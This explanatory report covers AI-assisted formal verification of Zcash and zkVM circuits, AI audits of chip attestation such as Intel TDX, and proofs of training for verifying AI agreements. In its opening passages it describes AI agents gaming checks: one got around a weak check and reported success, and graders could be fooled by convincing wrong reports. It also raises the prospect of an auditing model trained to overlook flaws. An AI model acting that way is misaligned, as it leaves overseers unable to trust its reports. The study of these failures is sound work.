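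Automated checks can catch an invented axiom, because Lean and similar systems can list everything a proof assumes. They are less useful against a specification that is too weak. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, including encryption algorithms and internet protocols. A prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, but some defects survived. One encoder was correct for only one of its parameter sets, and a key derivation with transposed parts passed every condition. In another case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success. The paper's main lesson is that agents achieve only what they get feedback on.

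A correct proof can also prove the wrong statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a contribution with 21 auxiliary theorems that Lean had accepted, none of which was a step towards the target theorem. The target remained unproved, so counting theorems would have given a false impression of progress. The paper also warns about undefined operations such as division by zero, which gives 0 in Lean rather than an error. If a specification requires a circuit to output a/b but doesn't exclude b = 0, a circuit that outputs 0 in that case satisfies the specification, even if the application should have rejected the input.

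People therefore have to read the theorem statements, but these are usually much shorter than the proofs. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Four weeks later, people were still arguing over whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did. Although the statements were short, they were hard to review because they used 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of ones that other mathematicians had already examined.

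It is probably safest for people to settle the theorem statement before the agent starts. Axiom did this when an AI agent proved properties of the hashing circuits in its OpenVM zkVM. Axiom's staff treat the extracted circuit and the specification as trusted inputs that people must review. The Lean comparator then checks that the agent hasn't altered the theorem it was given. Under those rules, a model that ran into the empty-message problem could not have changed the type of the message. It would have had to leave the proof unfinished, and someone would have looked into why.

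Developers can also test a specification by deleting a constraint from the circuit. If the proof still passes, either the constraint was redundant or the specification doesn't require what the constraint enforces. For instance, if the specification for the zero-test circuit covers only an input of zero, the proof would still pass without in·out = 0. An especially good test for Zcash would be to run the proof against the version of the circuit that contained the Orchard flaw, which should make the proof fail.

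### What the Ironwood proof has to cover

Ironwood, the pool that replaces Orchard in Zcash, opened on July 28, 2026. According to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026), Ironwood reuses the repaired Orchard circuit and the Halo2 proof system with minor modifications, and its developers have formally verified it. About 40,000 ZEC moved to Ironwood that day, while 3.6 million remained in Orchard, which now permits only withdrawals.

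AI made the schedule possible. In The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), published three weeks before the launch, developers said that AI-assisted verification had reduced years of work to weeks. Speed mattered because users had to decide whether to move their money while Orchard's history was still in doubt.

The Zcash Protocol Developers (2026) state in their documentation that Ironwood "runs a formally verified Orchard circuit". Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe, quoted by The Block, went further and credited the project with "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". Bowe's claim requires more than a verified circuit.

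The property to prove is balance integrity, which means that people can never withdraw more value from the pool than has been put in, whatever sequence of transactions they make. A proof has to show that each transaction balances, that every spent note exists, and that nobody can spend a note twice. Those results apply to the live network only if a dishonest prover can't forge a Halo2 proof and the verifier software works as intended. Even a complete proof would rest on cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems on elliptic curves. A prover who could solve those problems might be able to counterfeit coins even if the code had no bugs.

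The word "undetectable" reasonably narrows Bowe's claim. A bug in the public arithmetic could also create money, but someone who recalculated the public totals could notice it. Such bugs are still worth ruling out, even with a proof about hidden counterfeiting. In June 2026, Runtime Verification's *Grant Application* proposed verifying the code that Zebra, one of the programs that run the Zcash network, uses to add, subtract and read amounts. The company pointed out that every balance check depends on this code and that a bug there could create or destroy ZEC.

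Given Orchard's history, the link to the running code deserves more attention than any other part of the Ironwood work. In its mid-July report, zkSecurity said it was working with Project Tachyon, one of the teams behind Ironwood, on a version that a machine would check against Halo2's actual constraints, with people reviewing the specifications at every level. That would remove both of the main weaknesses in zkSecurity's first proof. For users, that check would be a much better guide to how much "verified" means than the number of theorems.

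StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026), published the same month, presents a proof for another private payment system, with a clearly stated scope. It covers the protocol's logic and shows that every change to the pool's state is valid. StarkWare released all of the Lean files, so anyone can rerun the checker. But proofs at that level would not reveal a flaw in the underlying proof system, such as the one in stwo-cairo.

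### Most of a zkVM remains unproved

A zkVM has many more parts than Orchard's circuit, and Kolozyan and colleagues found no zkVM that anyone had verified end to end. They divide the verification work according to what each part must guarantee. Proving soundness doesn't require verifying the witness program or the prover, because a sound verifier rejects false statements whatever the prover does.

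| Part of the zkVM | State of the proofs |
|---|---|
| Constraints for processor instructions | Proofs for many zkVMs |
| Dedicated circuits for hashing and similar operations | Proofs for a few circuits |
| Arguments that link groups of constraints | Almost none |
| Proof system | Work on the mathematical building blocks, not yet connected to production code |
| Verifier | One matches a specification that nobody has proved sound |
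| Witness program (needed only for completeness) | A research prototype |

Even in the first row, most proofs cover soundness but not the converse, that every honest run of the processor has a valid witness.

The critical flaws that AI auditors found in two zkVM projects were outside the part that machine-checked proofs cover best. The stwo-cairo flaw affected the argument that links groups of constraints. The OpenVM flaw was in library code that runs inside the zkVM, so even a complete proof of the zkVM itself would not have revealed it.

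The other rows are difficult for several reasons. Tools that translate Rust into a proof assistant support only part of the language, and the fastest cryptographic code often uses features outside that part. The number of dedicated circuits is also growing, because some zkVMs can generate them automatically for code that runs often. Kolozyan and colleagues suggest checking the generator's output automatically instead of writing a new proof for each circuit.

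Proofs also go out of date. zkVM developers may release several versions a year, and some proofs in the survey concern code no longer in use. Developers introduced the stwo-cairo flaw while reorganising the code, so a proof about the previous version would have been falsely reassuring unless they reran it against the new code. AI makes new proofs easier to write, but Kolozyan and colleagues consider AI-generated proofs a poor fit for the automated checks that developers run after every change. They point to RISC Zero's integration as a model, in which a solver-based tool checks circuits as part of normal development.

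Trail of Bits' audit of the Miden zkVM produced 95 Lean proofs. As Dahlgren explains, agents built a Lean model of the component that executes Miden's instructions, and the proofs show that routines covering a large part of the core library behave correctly in that model. Application developers benefit directly, because a mistake in a shared routine could affect every program that calls it.

The Miden proofs are about programs, and they assume that the virtual machine executes instructions as the model describes. They don't show that Miden's constraints force a dishonest prover to follow those instructions. The first row of the table covers that question for other zkVMs. The two kinds of proof can be combined. If the constraints are proved to allow only correct execution, and a routine is proved correct whenever the machine executes it properly, then a valid proof from the zkVM implies that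 the routine's result is correct. This holds only if both proofs use the same description of the machine.

### When the checker is wrong

A flaw in the proof checker could undermine all of these results by letting it accept a proof of something false. Lean's kernel, the core of its checker, is small, but users can choose to trust other code as well. The early Orchard projects use a Lean command called native_decide for some calculations, such as confirming that a matrix in the hash function Poseidon has an inverse. The command runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so these proofs also rely on the Lean compiler being correct. The post's statements that the kernel checked every theorem, and that the Poseidon project has no axioms, are therefore slightly too strong.

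*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows how hard it can be to make a checker trustworthy. AI agents built machine-verified programs that check the answers of automated solvers. The researchers put a formal description of one of the languages involved through six independent reviews before settling on it. It failed four of them, although it had fully passed the agents' validator every time.

In the fourth round, the reviewer produced a working attack that made the system report a false result as both validated and certified. Two parts of the system read a specially written name differently, so one part approved a slightly different question from the one the other had answered. The researchers fixed the problem and kept the attack as a permanent test. The attack could succeed even if every machine-checked step was correct, because the error was in the unproved code that read the input. Many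 of the errors in HACL* were also in unproved supporting code.

AI auditors are well suited to searching for concrete counterexamples, because the search doesn't require understanding the whole proof and anyone can rerun a counterexample. The agent that wrote the proof should not be the only one searching, since the agents' own tests passed in every round.

### Security proofs written for people

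Machine-checked proofs of code usually assume that the cryptographic design is secure. Researchers typically argue for the design's security in a paper, with a written proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. They often describe the attack as a game and change its rules in small steps, calculating how much each change could affect the attacker's chance of winning. If one of these calculations is wrong, the scheme may lack the security they claimed, even if the software matches the paper exactly.

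Models can find such errors. In *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Mohnblatt (2026) describes how Google's Gemini, acting as a hostile reviewer, found a bug that people had missed. The bug was in a paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev on succinct proofs. The paper's definition required two objects to agree in every case, but its construction made them agree only with high probability. The proof of the main theorem needed them to agree in every case, because an attacker who can choose the random values can search for the exceptions. Two outside experts confirmed the gap, and Guan and Yogev added a warning to their paper.

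The experts were needed because software can't decide whether a reported gap in a written argument is real. A forged proof can settle a dispute about code, but a gap in a written argument may not lead to an attack, and the theorem might still be true for another reason. The lack of an automatic check also makes it harder to train or test a model.

Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, try to solve this by writing down the experts' judgment. Their system, A0, uses three documents they call books: an audit playbook that guides the search for flaws, an answerbook that lists the known flaws in each test case, and a grading playbook that sets out how much credit a report should get. When the books don't settle a case, human experts decide it and revise the books so that later reports of the same kind get consistent scores.

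This design depends on experts because a fixed answer key would reward an agent for finding known flaws but might mark a new one as a false alarm. Expert review lets the agent get credit for a new flaw, but the scores are then only as reliable as the experts' understanding of the proof. An agent trained on those scores could also learn to write reports that convince the graders even when they are wrong, which is a risk with any judge that doesn't check the mathematics mechanically.

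The alternative is to make the security proof machine-checkable as well. *ShannonProver* (2026) tests AI agents on proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for cryptographic games. Agents working directly with EasyCrypt often failed. They mistook an unhelpful change for progress, chose a lemma because its name looked relevant, or took a permitted step that led to a dead end much later. These mistakes waste time but don't create false confidence, because the proof remains unfinished. Experts still have to write the specification, including what the attacker can do and what counts as a win. An agent could also prove a security theorem about an attacker weaker than the real one.

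## Compute attestations: what an AI audit can and cannot check

A verifier who accepts a compute attestation has to trust the hardware and software that signed it, while a zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the prover's computer. Proposals for verifying compliance with rules on AI still rely on attestations. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, judged that cryptographic proofs of computation were too inefficient for the largest training runs and proposed a system built on attested chips instead.

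### What governance proposals ask for

In Shavit's design, a government or international body wants to know whether an AI developer has broken a rule, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer keeps records of its training runs, and inspectors check whether every snapshot from a random sample of chips fits a declared run. Attestation has to show that the chips ran the logging firmware.

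Sampling makes this practical. If 1 percent of the developer's chips took part in a forbidden run and kept snapshots of it, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But if a software flaw lets the developer falsify the log and still pass attestation, the developer can exploit it on every chip, so a larger sample doesn't help.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which chips sign "workload certificates" stating which code and data produced a model. To enforce a limit on computation, the certificates have to be complete as well as genuine. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units and ten chips each attest to 90, for a total of 900. If the developer withheld certificates from two more chips that also did 90 units each, the real total is 1,080, although every signature is valid. The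 paper suggests that secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, might prevent a developer from skipping or deleting certificates. Secure boot can't reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about, so the paper proposes supply-chain monitoring, inspections and intelligence work to find them.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This "guarantee processor" could sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (arithmetic operations) without revealing the exact figure. They want the design to be "fully open source and auditable" so that rival states could trust it.

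No existing compute attestation system could withstand a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying compliance with rules on data centers could become possible within a few years, with serious effort. It proposes using narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked.

The US government is considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which concerns where exported AI chips are, not what they compute. Congress may add it to its annual defense bill. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The options for checking a chip's location include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry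 Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government up to a year to start requiring such mechanisms on exported chips.

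A location check could still be a first step towards attested workloads, since both need chips that can make trustworthy signed statements.

### One attestation, link by link

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a good example because outsiders have publicly reviewed part of it. TDX protects a virtual machine (a software-defined computer running on shared hardware) from the host, which is the operator's own software on the same server. It is a feature of ordinary server processors, but it matters for AI too because, according to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, Nvidia's protected computing on AI chips uses such virtual machines as its "trust anchor".

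Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, describe the main parts. An attestation depends on five links:

1. The processor holds secret keys, and a component called MCHECK verifies the server's configuration.
2. Small loader programs check and start the TDX module, the firmware that isolates the virtual machine. As the host builds the virtual machine, the module hashes its contents, and the result is called a measurement.
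3. The virtual machine requests a report with its measurements and the platform's configuration. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, signs the report, which is then called a quote.
4. Intel's certificate service lets anyone confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel platform.
5. The verifier's software checks the signatures and compares the measurements and firmware versions with a policy that says what is acceptable.

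| Link | Is the code public? | Published AI-assisted audit | What would let a false report pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and startup checks | Not for MCHECK | None known | Someone copies a key, or an unsafe configuration passes |
| TDX module and loaders | Yes for the module | Google with Intel, 2026 (loaders only briefly) | The host can alter the virtual machine without changing its measurement |
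| Quoting enclave | Yes | None known | It signs a report that the platform didn't produce |
| Certificate service | Runs on Intel's own servers | None known | It certifies a fake key or lists a vulnerable platform as up to date |
| Verifier's software and policy | Yes for Intel's library; each verifier sets its own policy | None known | The software accepts a wrong measurement, or the policy allows a vulnerable version |

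Intel or others may have audited more of these links with AI without publishing the results. The 2026 review excluded the quoting enclave, and its reviewers could not read MCHECK because Intel doesn't release the source code.

A dishonest operator needs a usable flaw in only one of the five links. If each link had an independent 5 percent chance of containing one, the chance of at least one flawed link would be about 23 percent. Auditing the TDX module alone would lower that only to about 19 percent, even if the audit removed every flaw in the module.

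### What the reviews of the TDX module found

Google and Intel first reviewed TDX before its release. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities, which Intel dealt with before production. Only two were memory errors, and logic flaws were the most common type, according to SecurityWeek. Intel then published the code so others could review it.

The 2025 review covered version 1.5, which had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Some of the new code lets a running virtual machine move to another server. Valamehr (2026) reports for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Google found five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements in five months. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

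The most serious flaw, rated 7.9 out of 10, affected virtual machines that move between servers. The module checked an arriving machine's settings, but a malicious host could change them before the transfer was complete, then turn on a debugging mode that gave it full access to the machine's private memory. A customer might already have checked the attestation and handed over confidential data. The attestation was true when the hardware signed it but no longer described the machine after the move.

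The same problem would last longer under rules on AI training, because a large run can take months. Baker and colleagues note that the monitoring firmware must be present throughout the run, not just during checks. They suggest, for example, a hardware counter that records when other firmware runs, or attestation requests at random times.

Google also used its Gemini models in the review, where they were most useful for a class of flaw called Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a check and continues before the result is known. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results of that work, but side effects can still reveal secret memory. Developers have to find the risky places in their code and add a protective instruction to each one.

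Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates. Others concerned memory that the supposed attacker could already read, or limits that the structure of the data enforced anyway. It took Google's experts about three days to reduce the 200 reports to 16 distinct code patterns:

| Result | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Real, but Intel had already protected the code | 9 |
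| New, and acknowledged by Intel as affecting security | 5 |
| Exploitable only on different hardware | 2 |

The five new patterns led to three of the review's five official vulnerabilities, each rated 4.1 out of 10. The nine that Intel had already protected show that Gemini could recognise genuine cases, but they don't give a detection rate because Swidowski and colleagues don't say how many protected places it overlooked.

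Gemini did less well on memory corruption and logic errors. Its reports often looked accurate, and many of its mistakes were ones a person might make, so checking them took a long time. Sometimes it reported a missing check because it had overlooked the line that performed it. The team found that a model rarely reversed a conclusion within a conversation, so they had separate sessions review each report. The module's code alone roughly filled the model's context window, leaving no room for the specifications. Gemini also performed poorly under the unusual threat model, in which the operator's own software is the attacker.

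The review used Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, and a current model would probably do better. The amount of expert work still matters for governance, because an inspectorate that could pay for the five hours of computing might not have anyone able to do the three days of checking.

In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported several more TDX firmware vulnerabilities that could let a malicious host "bypass attestation checks" or decrypt protected memory, and said that Google had updated its servers. One of Intel's advisories from the same day, Intel (2026), lists a high-severity authentication error in module versions up to 1.5.28. The fixes from the joint review had arrived in versions 1.5.24 and 1.5.25, so code that had just been through an expert, AI-assisted review still contained a serious flaw. Gemini and Google's experts didn't necessarily overlook it, because the review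 concentrated on newer features and Intel doesn't say when the error entered the code. Intel's employees found the error, and the advisory doesn't mention AI.

### Flaws in the verifier's software and in the protocol

A perfect TDX module would be of little use if the verifier accepted bad quotes. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw in its quote verification library that could cause an "integrity failure in measurement" (Intel, 2026). Intel rated its severity 8.9 out of 10 and said an attacker could use it over a network without special privileges. The advisory gives few details, but since the measurement identifies the software, the worst case is presumably that the library would approve software the policy forbids. A second advisory (Intel, 2026) describes a less serious flaw, in which the library left out information customers needed to judge a platform's security. Intel's employees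 found both flaws, and Intel has released fixes.

The verification library looks like the best place in the chain to use an AI auditor. Its source code is public, and it has a clear job: to reject every quote that doesn't meet the rules. An auditor could construct a false quote and give it to the unmodified library. If the library accepted the quote, that would prove it has a bug, much as Axiom's forged proof did for stwo-cairo.

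A verifier can also replace this link without the chipmaker's help. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) told users of its Ethereum services that the flaw in the second advisory didn't affect them, because Flashbots doesn't use Intel's library. Two rival states could each write their own verification software, run both programs on the same quotes and investigate any disagreement.

The policy also needs checking. An AI auditor could read it and point out that it accepts an old version, but couldn't know about a vulnerability that the chipmaker was keeping secret. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that verifiers compare a platform's report with a signed reference, which helps only if the reference is current. Intel shipped the fixes from the joint review between September and December 2025, but planned to wait until the public disclosure on February 10, 2026 to start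 the process that lets verifiers confirm a platform has them. Until then, an unpatched machine could presumably still pass as up to date.

Some flaws are in a protocol's design rather than in any one program. Researchers at TU Dresden used formal verification to study protocols that combine attestation with TLS, the standard way to secure internet connections. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, explains that several of these protocols allowed relay attacks, in which an attacker uses a genuine report from one machine to authenticate a connection to another. Under an AI agreement, an operator could in principle use a report from a compliant data center to authenticate a connection to a hidden one. An audit that compares the code with the protocol's specification would miss this flaw, because the specification itself is wrong.

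AMD's competing technology, SEV-SNP, has had similar problems. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed "Fabricked", a flaw in how AMD processors route memory during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host could use it to forge attestation reports with software alone. That month, Google Cloud announced a fix for what appears to be the same flaw. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to check the signature on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. That flaw was near the bottom of the chain, where outsiders usually have the least code to read.

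### Physical attacks on memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret attestation keys. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between a memory module and the motherboard to record the data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than $1,000 to build and that the attack worked on fully updated machines that still had "trusted" status. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

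Intel and AMD both encrypt this memory deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats, and enough repetitions can reveal a key.

Whoever has the attestation key can sign any report. The signature is valid, the certificate service confirms that the key is genuine, and the report can contain whatever measurement the policy requires. Researchers have used extracted keys to run AI workloads on Nvidia chips without protection while still passing attestation. A developer trying to break a promise to run only approved training software would want to do the same.

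No code audit would have caught this attack, because it doesn't need a programming error. It would work even if the TDX module had been correctly proven to match its specification, because the design wrongly assumes that nobody can watch the memory's wiring. An AI auditor could read the design documents and usefully warn, before the chip is built, that deterministic encryption is risky if the operator is the attacker, but it couldn't tell whether someone had attached a device to a particular server.

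SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. That decision is easier to defend for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly worry about other tenants and remote attackers and can expect the provider to guard its buildings. Under an AI agreement, however, the inspected party owns the building and employs the guards, so it controls physical access to the hardware.

The governance proposals therefore add physical protection. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that erases the signing key if anyone tries to open it. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras and also consider monitoring chips from outside, with devices that record network traffic or power use. These devices can be simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can help design them. An AI auditor could check their software, but a person still has to inspect the seals.

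### What rivals would need before relying on an audit

Google was in a good position to review TDX. Intel's engineers answered its questions, it had test hardware, and it could use its own model. Google also sells Intel's technology to its cloud customers, so both companies benefited from finding the flaws. Two states that suspect each other of cheating would have none of these advantages by default.

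They would first need the same source code for every link that matters. A clean report on the public TDX module doesn't cover MCHECK. Baker and colleagues accept that full disclosure would expose valuable trade secrets, but note that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs.

Each side would also have to confirm that the audited code is the code on the chips. The usual way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Each side can then hash its own copy and compare the result with the measurement in the attestation. If the build isn't reproducible, the hashes differ even when nobody has cheated, so the comparison is useless. If some of the software is private, such as a developer's training code, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides jointly run a compliant startup on trusted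 equipment and record the measurements it produces.

This comparison is reliable only if the chip and its firmware report measurements accurately. Malicious firmware could report the measurement of the genuine version, and a chip could contain a hidden circuit that isn't in its published design. To check for hidden circuits, inspectors would have to take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scan them under a microscope. An AI auditor could help compare the scans with the design, but someone would have to produce the scans first.

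The parties would need comparably strong models as well. If one side's auditor is much better, that side may know about flaws the other can't find. Borrowing the rival's model wouldn't solve this, because its owner could see the submitted code and might have trained the model to overlook a particular flaw. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained an auditing model this way, but a state worried about hidden circuits would have to consider it. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't be able to choose the auditor, its instructions or which of its reports the other side sees.

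Suspicion can also undermine simpler measures, such as location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the concern that foreign governments may distrust American chips that report their location. Letting those governments audit the tracking code with their own tools might reduce their distrust, if they could also check that the chips contained the same code.

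Perhaps the hardest problem is that a party whose audit finds a flaw in the attestation software may have a reason to hide it. An inspected developer could use the flaw to forge reports, and an inspector could use it to learn the developer's secrets if it exposed them. Ordinary disclosure works because the finder and the vendor usually both want the flaw fixed. Rivals would both want that only if each expected the other to find the same flaw soon.

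### The case for cheap audits on both sides

AI auditors might encourage both sides to report flaws, because neither can count on a flaw staying secret for long if both can scan the same code in an afternoon. The two sides don't have to trust each other's models or agree on a method. Each can run its own auditor in private and share only the findings, preferably with a demonstration that the other side can repeat on a test machine. During its review, Google built a toolkit for running such demonstrations on real TDX hardware, although Gemini didn't use it.

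Cheap audits also suit software that changes often. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. Auditors would then have four new versions to check each year, and few governments could assemble a team of trusted human experts that often. Simon Johnson, who works on confidential computing at Intel, said after the joint review that AI "can be used at scale to perform security assurance on complex products". Valamehr quotes him in Intel's announcement, so the remark is partly publicity, but the five-hour scan supports it for one class of flaw.

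The software could also be much smaller than today's, because a verification system wouldn't need most of the functions of a general-purpose computer. Baker and colleagues point out that Linux has millions of lines of code, while some hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart) have only tens of thousands of lines open to attack. A small, single-purpose verifier would probably suit AI auditors, as isolated circuits did, and it would also be easier to verify formally.

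### Where the case breaks down

Both sides' auditors may miss the same flaw, especially if their models are similar. The inspected developer also has an advantage because it needs only one flaw, can search for as long as it likes, and doesn't have to publish what it finds. Better models help it as much as they help the inspectors. The inspectors gain an advantage only if they search first and fix what they find before anyone relies on the system.

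Flaws in hardware are difficult to fix. Developers can patch most firmware, but not the code that a manufacturer has burned permanently into a chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that learned of a permanent flaw after the chips were installed might have to choose between paying for replacements and accepting attestations that someone could forge.

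Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, including monitoring from outside the chip, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, so that an agreement doesn't depend on attestations alone. If three independent layers each had a 20 percent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent. If the same AI auditor had checked both the attestation software and the network monitors, a blind spot in that auditor could weaken both.

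An AI auditor would probably be most useful before the chips are made. At that stage, the two sides could still correct the circuit design, the permanent startup code and the choice of memory encryption, and doing so would only cause a delay.

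## Proofs of training: what an AI audit can and cannot check

A compute attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip that signs it. A proof of training can avoid this because the verifier checks a record of the run itself. The verifier can either repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the record, or check a cryptographic proof that every step followed the declared rules. Repeating parts of the training is practical for large models but gives only statistical evidence. Cryptographic proofs give a much stronger guarantee but are far too slow for frontier models.

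Both approaches rely on commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large piece of data, such as a training set or a model's weights, that prevents the trainer from changing the data later without detection.

### Replaying part of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) set the pattern for the first approach. The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves, signatures of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

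The saved weights and the recomputed ones rarely match exactly, because different chips can round the same calculation differently, so the verifier needs a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) counts a training interval as valid if the distance between the two sets of weights is at most a threshold ε. That threshold also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. Researchers soon attacked the scheme, for example in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

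*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. The verifier also tests whether the model has temporarily overfitted to the data the trainer claims to have just used. Such overfitting would be hard to explain if the trainer had used other data. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures catch every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature and work with most ways of training large models.

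The verifier chooses how much of a training run to repeat, and repeating 1 percent takes about 1 percent of the run's computing power. But the chance of catching a lie depends on how many intervals are false. Suppose a record has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 at random. If 10 of the 1,000 are false, the verifier catches at least one about 65 percent of the time. If only one is false, the chance falls to 10 percent, and one false interval might be enough to switch to weights from a different run. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning segments in a data center that both sides trust.

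An AI auditor could usefully review the code that selects intervals, checks signatures and compares weights. But it couldn't tell from the code alone whether the tolerance for differences in weights excludes every false training history. Whether it does depends on how training behaves, which researchers mostly learn by trying to fool the verifier.

### Proving every step

In the cryptographic approach, the trainer turns each training step into a circuit, commits to the data and starting weights, and proves that it correctly computed the forward pass (the model's prediction), the backward pass (which calculates how to change the weights) and the update. The verifier checks a short proof without seeing the data or weights. If the proof system is sound, the verifier can conclude that the declared steps turn the committed starting weights into the committed final ones.

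Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum in a few rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the prover answers, which halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. For functions that are hard to write as equations, such as exponentials, the proof uses lookup tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

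Early systems handled small models. *zkDL* (2023) and Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) both reached 10 million parameters. Later work turned to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also commits to a manifest of data sources, preprocessing and licences, proves that each batch was chosen by the declared rule, and folds the step proofs into one certificate.

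*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less computation. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The paper calls this a proof of training, but the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

| Source | What the trainer proves | Largest model | Proving time |
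|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Each batch update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | Each training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step, plus 218 for commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | Each LoRA step, with one example | 13 billion, mostly frozen | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Each LoRA step and the choice of data | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
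| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

These times come from different hardware, networks and security settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Kaizen, for example, produces a compact proof that covers many steps, which may explain part of the large gap between its time and zkDL's.

Proving even a fine-tuning run takes a lot of compute. At 249 seconds per step, proving 100,000 one-example steps would take one GPU 288 days, not counting the commitments. The trainer could spread the work over 288 GPUs and finish in a day, because it can prove the steps in parallel once it has run them.

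Proofs of frontier training are much further from being practical. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the compute needed to prove a LoRA step at about 1,000 times that needed to run it. If that ratio held for full training, proving a three-month run would occupy the same GPUs for 250 years. The true figure could be higher, because full training updates every weight. Much of the overhead arises because the proof uses arithmetic modulo a large prime instead of the 8- and 16-bit arithmetic that AI chips are built for, and because it must account for every intermediate value.

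A trainer could commit to every step and prove only a random sample, as an earlier system called VeriML does for small models. Proving 1 percent of steps would cut the overhead from 1,000 times to about 10 times, but a single false step would go undetected 99 percent of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as still needing research and development, which seems right for models near the frontier.

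### One training step as a circuit

A model with a single weight shows what an auditor would have to check. The model predicts y by multiplying an input x by its weight w. The current weight is 2.3, and the training example says that x = 3 should give y = 6. The prediction is 6.9, so the error is 0.9. For the usual squared-error loss (half the square of the error), the gradient g is the error times x, or 2.7. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the update is

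w′ = w − ηg = 2.3 − 0.27 = 2.03.

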